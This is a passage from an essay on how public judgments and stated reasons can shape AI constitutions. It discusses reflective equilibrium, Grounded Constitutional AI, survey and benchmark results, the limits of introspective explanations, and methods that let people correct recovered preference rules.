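Reflective equilibrium usually describes one person working out their own views. Some philosophers have tried to include the public through surveys or interviews. The political theorist Alice Baderin proposed in 2017 that philosophers use the public's judgments about particular cases but not its theories, because ordinary people's judgments are more independent of the principles under test. The philosopher may reject some of these judgments, but one who always does so isn't seriously using the method. In Movva and colleagues'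 relabelling, the public also supplies the judgments and experts decide which to revise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a difficulty with such proposals is that the people who made the judgments don't take part in adjusting them.

Critics doubt that reflection improves the judgments, because beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be wrong. Someone who starts with cruel convictions and holds them firmly enough may end with a consistent set of cruel principles. Reflection doesn't remove ordinary biases either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported in 2015 that the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders reply that people can account for such findings within the method, for example by distrusting a judgment that changes with the order of the cases. This seems reasonable,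 but it makes the method slow and leaves room for people to reach different conclusions.

### Adding reasons to the comparisons

Bell and colleagues try to get closer to people's values by using what annotators write as well as what they choose. They introduce their method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), with a pair of responses from HelpSteer2. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response says it doesn't speak whatever language that is and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, longer response says it doesn't understand the words "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context.

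The annotator preferred the longer response and explained the choice in terms of tone. They described the shorter response as "a little snarky" and its request to write in English as dismissive, while the longer one seemed more open to a playful exchange. The longer response also identified the exact words that caused the trouble, so a language model given only the choice could easily have proposed a rule in favour of detail. Adding that rule to a constitution would make answers longer without making them kinder.

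Bell and colleagues use reasons like these to derive what they call contextual principles, which come from people's experience of particular answers. They argue that these principles are not enough, because people rarely comment on faults that a model no longer has, such as insulting its users. They therefore add general principles, which come from people's statements about how AI should behave whatever the task. They take these statements from the survey that PRISM's participants completed before talking to any model.

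Bell and colleagues counted keywords to compare the two sources. Words related to fairness appear in 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 explanations and 11.5% of the PRISM statements, and words related to safety appear in 2.5% and 10.7%. Words related to directness are more common in the HelpSteer2 explanations (14.2% versus 8.3%). The sources differ in their participants and questions, and a keyword count is a crude measure, but the results fit the argument that comparisons miss concerns that seldom arise in conversation.

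The method has four stages:

1. A language model turns each explanation or statement into one or more general principles. From a participant who wanted AI to be friendly, avoid vile responses and remember past conversations, it produces a separate principle for each wish.
2. An algorithm groups similar principles. For the contextual ones, the researchers set how similar two principles must be to share a group, instead of fixing the number of groups in advance. For the general ones, they use a method intended to keep different groups of participants represented, with at least three statements behind each cluster.
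3. A language model summarises the principles nearest the centre of each group, usually five of them.
4. The researchers score the summaries and keep the best five from each source.

They score a contextual principle by how well it predicts the annotators' choices:

score = correct votes / (all votes + 9).

The added 9 penalises principles that rarely apply. In the invented dataset of 200 pairs used earlier, the principle about numbered lists had 24 correct votes out of 30 and would score 24/39, or 62%. The one about concrete examples would score 52/89, or 58%, and the one about black tuxedos 3/12, or 25%. Inverse constitutional AI, which puts more weight on coverage, ranks the first two in the opposite order.

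There are no choices to test general principles against, so the researchers score each principle by how tightly the statements in its group cluster together. They treat this as a rough measure of consensus, but it can be far off, because a principle drawn from three people who wrote nearly the same sentence could outrank one drawn from fifty who expressed a shared concern in different words.

### What the survey of constitutions measured

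Bell and colleagues also ran inverse constitutional AI on the same HelpSteer2 comparisons, which gave them two constitutions of ten principles each. They recruited 101 people online and showed 51 of them both constitutions in full. Of those 51, 41 (80%) preferred the GCAI constitution for their own use. When asked which should govern AI for the US population, 40 chose the GCAI constitution, 10 chose the other and one had no preference. On moral grounding, 43 rated the GCAI constitution higher, 2 rated it lower and 6 rated the two equally. The paper reports this last result as a 96% win rate, which excludes ties.

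With 51 people, the margin of error on 80% is about 11 points, so the preference is clear. Its cause is less certain because the constitutions differ in two ways. GCAI derived its contextual principles from written reasons, and it took half of its principles, the general ones, from PRISM's statements of values. The other constitution is almost entirely advice to be clear, detailed and relevant, and none of its principles concerns truth, harm or fairness. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the GCAI constitution, and they may have liked it for the general principles alone. Comparing GCAI's five contextual principles with five from inverse constitutional AI would test whether the written reasons helped.

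When another 50 people rated six principles each, without seeing the constitutions they came from, the advantage disappeared. The principles from inverse constitutional AI had slightly higher average ratings on all nine questions, but most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest difference was in fairness, where these principles scored 4.33 out of 5 and the GCAI principles scored 4.08. Factual accuracy was the reason people gave most often for preferring one whole constitution, but it ranked only tenth of the 20 principles when people rated them separately.

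Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its principles. A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone objects to a sensible principle shown on its own. People agree that an AI should be clear and impartial, but they notice that honesty is missing from a list only when they compare the whole list with one that includes it. Either way, approval of single rules is weak evidence of what people would want in a constitution.

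The choice of constitution made little difference on standard benchmarks. The researchers trained two copies of Mistral-7B, one on each constitution. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the copy trained on the GCAI constitution scored 62.4% and the other 62.1%. On BBQ, a test of social bias, they scored 42.3% and 42.7%. The similar MMLU scores are unsurprising, because a principle about impartiality doesn't teach a model general knowledge, but the similar BBQ scores are more disappointing, since fairness was one of the main reasons people preferred the GCAI constitution.

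The models did behave differently when the researchers gave them 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers judged that 11% of the GCAI model's answers contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% of the other model's. The size of the difference is uncertain because the prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts and the researchers classified the answers themselves. Still, one would expect a constitution that mentions harm to produce a difference in this direction.

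### Whether people know their reasons

GCAI depends on annotators' explanations being better than a language model's guesses. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, gives reason to doubt this. In one experiment, shoppers said which pair of stockings in a row was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked to explain a choice often infer a plausible cause instead of observing the real one.

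An annotator may do the same. The person who judged the flurk pair could have favoured the longer response at a glance and noticed the tone of the other one only while writing the explanation. A language model also generates plausible reasons, so its agreement with the annotator wouldn't prove that either is right. The task can shape explanations too. Another HelpSteer2 annotator arranged an explanation under the headings "Helpfulness" and "Clarity", which look more like categories on a rating form than an account of the person's thinking.

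Researchers can test a stated reason by changing the response it refers to. If tone decided the flurk pair, removing "in English" and the remark about "whatever language that is" should make the shorter response win more often. If new annotators still preferred the longer response by the same margin, tone probably wasn't the cause.

But an explanation can be wrong about what caused a choice and still be evidence of what the annotator values. An annotator who calls a reply dismissive treats dismissiveness as a fault and a good reason to choose the other reply. Few people would defend a choice by saying that the answer was on the right. Written reasons may therefore be better evidence of the rules people would endorse than of the rules that guided them. But people may write what sounds respectable, and they might find a rule they gave less attractive once they saw everything it implied.

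### Letting people correct a recovered rule

A more direct approach is to show people the rule and let them change it. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this in their experiments on moral dilemmas and films. After each choice, some participants saw statements of what the model had inferred about their preferences on the three dimensions where the two options differed most. One group could affirm or remove each statement, and another could move each one along a five-point scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

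The method averages these responses into a weight for each dimension, counting a removed statement as zero. If a participant sees a statement of strength 0.5 four times and removes it once, the average is (3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.375, before rescaling. The model then looks for the list of weights θ that minimises

prediction penalty + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²,

where θ̄ is the list of weights from the participant's responses. The prediction penalty is the usual one for making the recorded choices improbable, and λ discourages large weights. The setting μ determines how much the person's word counts against their choices. If μ is zero, the model ignores the corrections. As μ grows, the weights move towards what the person said.

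The five-point scale improved predictions over a model without feedback by 2.3 percentage points in the dilemma experiment and 2.6 in the film experiment. The corrections helped less as the model saw more choices.

In every condition, participants preferred the summaries that included their corrections. Among those who affirmed or removed statements, this preference was more than twice as strong for films as for dilemmas, although their corrections had improved predictions only for dilemmas. People may simply like descriptions they helped write. The corrected summaries may also have described participants' values better, even where they were no better at predicting their choices.

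Accuracy can't decide between these explanations. For their accuracy results, the researchers set μ to the value that best predicted other participants' choices. For dilemmas this was nearly always between 0.01 and 1, while the version that participants used had a μ of 2. Someone who always picks action films and removes the statement "you love action films" may be wrong about their taste, or may wish they watched something else. A μ chosen for prediction will discount the correction in either case. That is sensible for recommending a film, but for a constitution it would mean listening to people's objections to a rule only when the objections predict their behaviour.

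Neither experiment involved chatbot answers, but Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied their method to such answers without participants. They found 15 dimensions, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance. Together these captured about 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. People correcting such a list would therefore be commenting on a small part of how answers differ.

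### Asking for the principles directly

In Collective Constitutional AI, which Huang and colleagues presented in 2024, participants propose principles for an AI and then vote on a subset of the proposals, according to Bell and colleagues. Nobody has to infer principles from comparisons, and a principle can be included even if existing models never break it. The votes also give the constitution some authority that one inferred from comparisons lacks, because people have seen and approved its principles.

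Bell and colleagues accept that their method doesn't provide this. The participants never saw the principles being scored, so Bell and colleagues describe these principles as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify before anyone trains a model on them. Rawls similarly required that competent judges be able to accept a principle after open discussion, however well it fitted their earlier judgments.

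Voting on principles has the opposite weakness to voting on answers. A voter may approve "act impartially" without considering what it means for a question about abortion, and two people may approve it while expecting different answers. Nearly all of Bell and colleagues' principles received high ratings when shown separately, which suggests that such votes would often fail to distinguish between principles. The votes also don't establish which principle should take priority when two conflict.

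Applying reflective equilibrium would mean asking people about rules and cases together. Researchers could show Chatbot Arena voters the recovered rule about refusals alongside some of the toxic answers they had voted for, and let them keep their votes, withdraw them or amend the rule. Some voters might limit the rule to requests that would harm nobody. Others might defend it unchanged, and the researchers would then have to argue openly that the interests of people outside the site outweigh the voters' preferences. People outside the site would need a say too, since the neighbour in the harassment example has more at stake than the visitor who typed the request.
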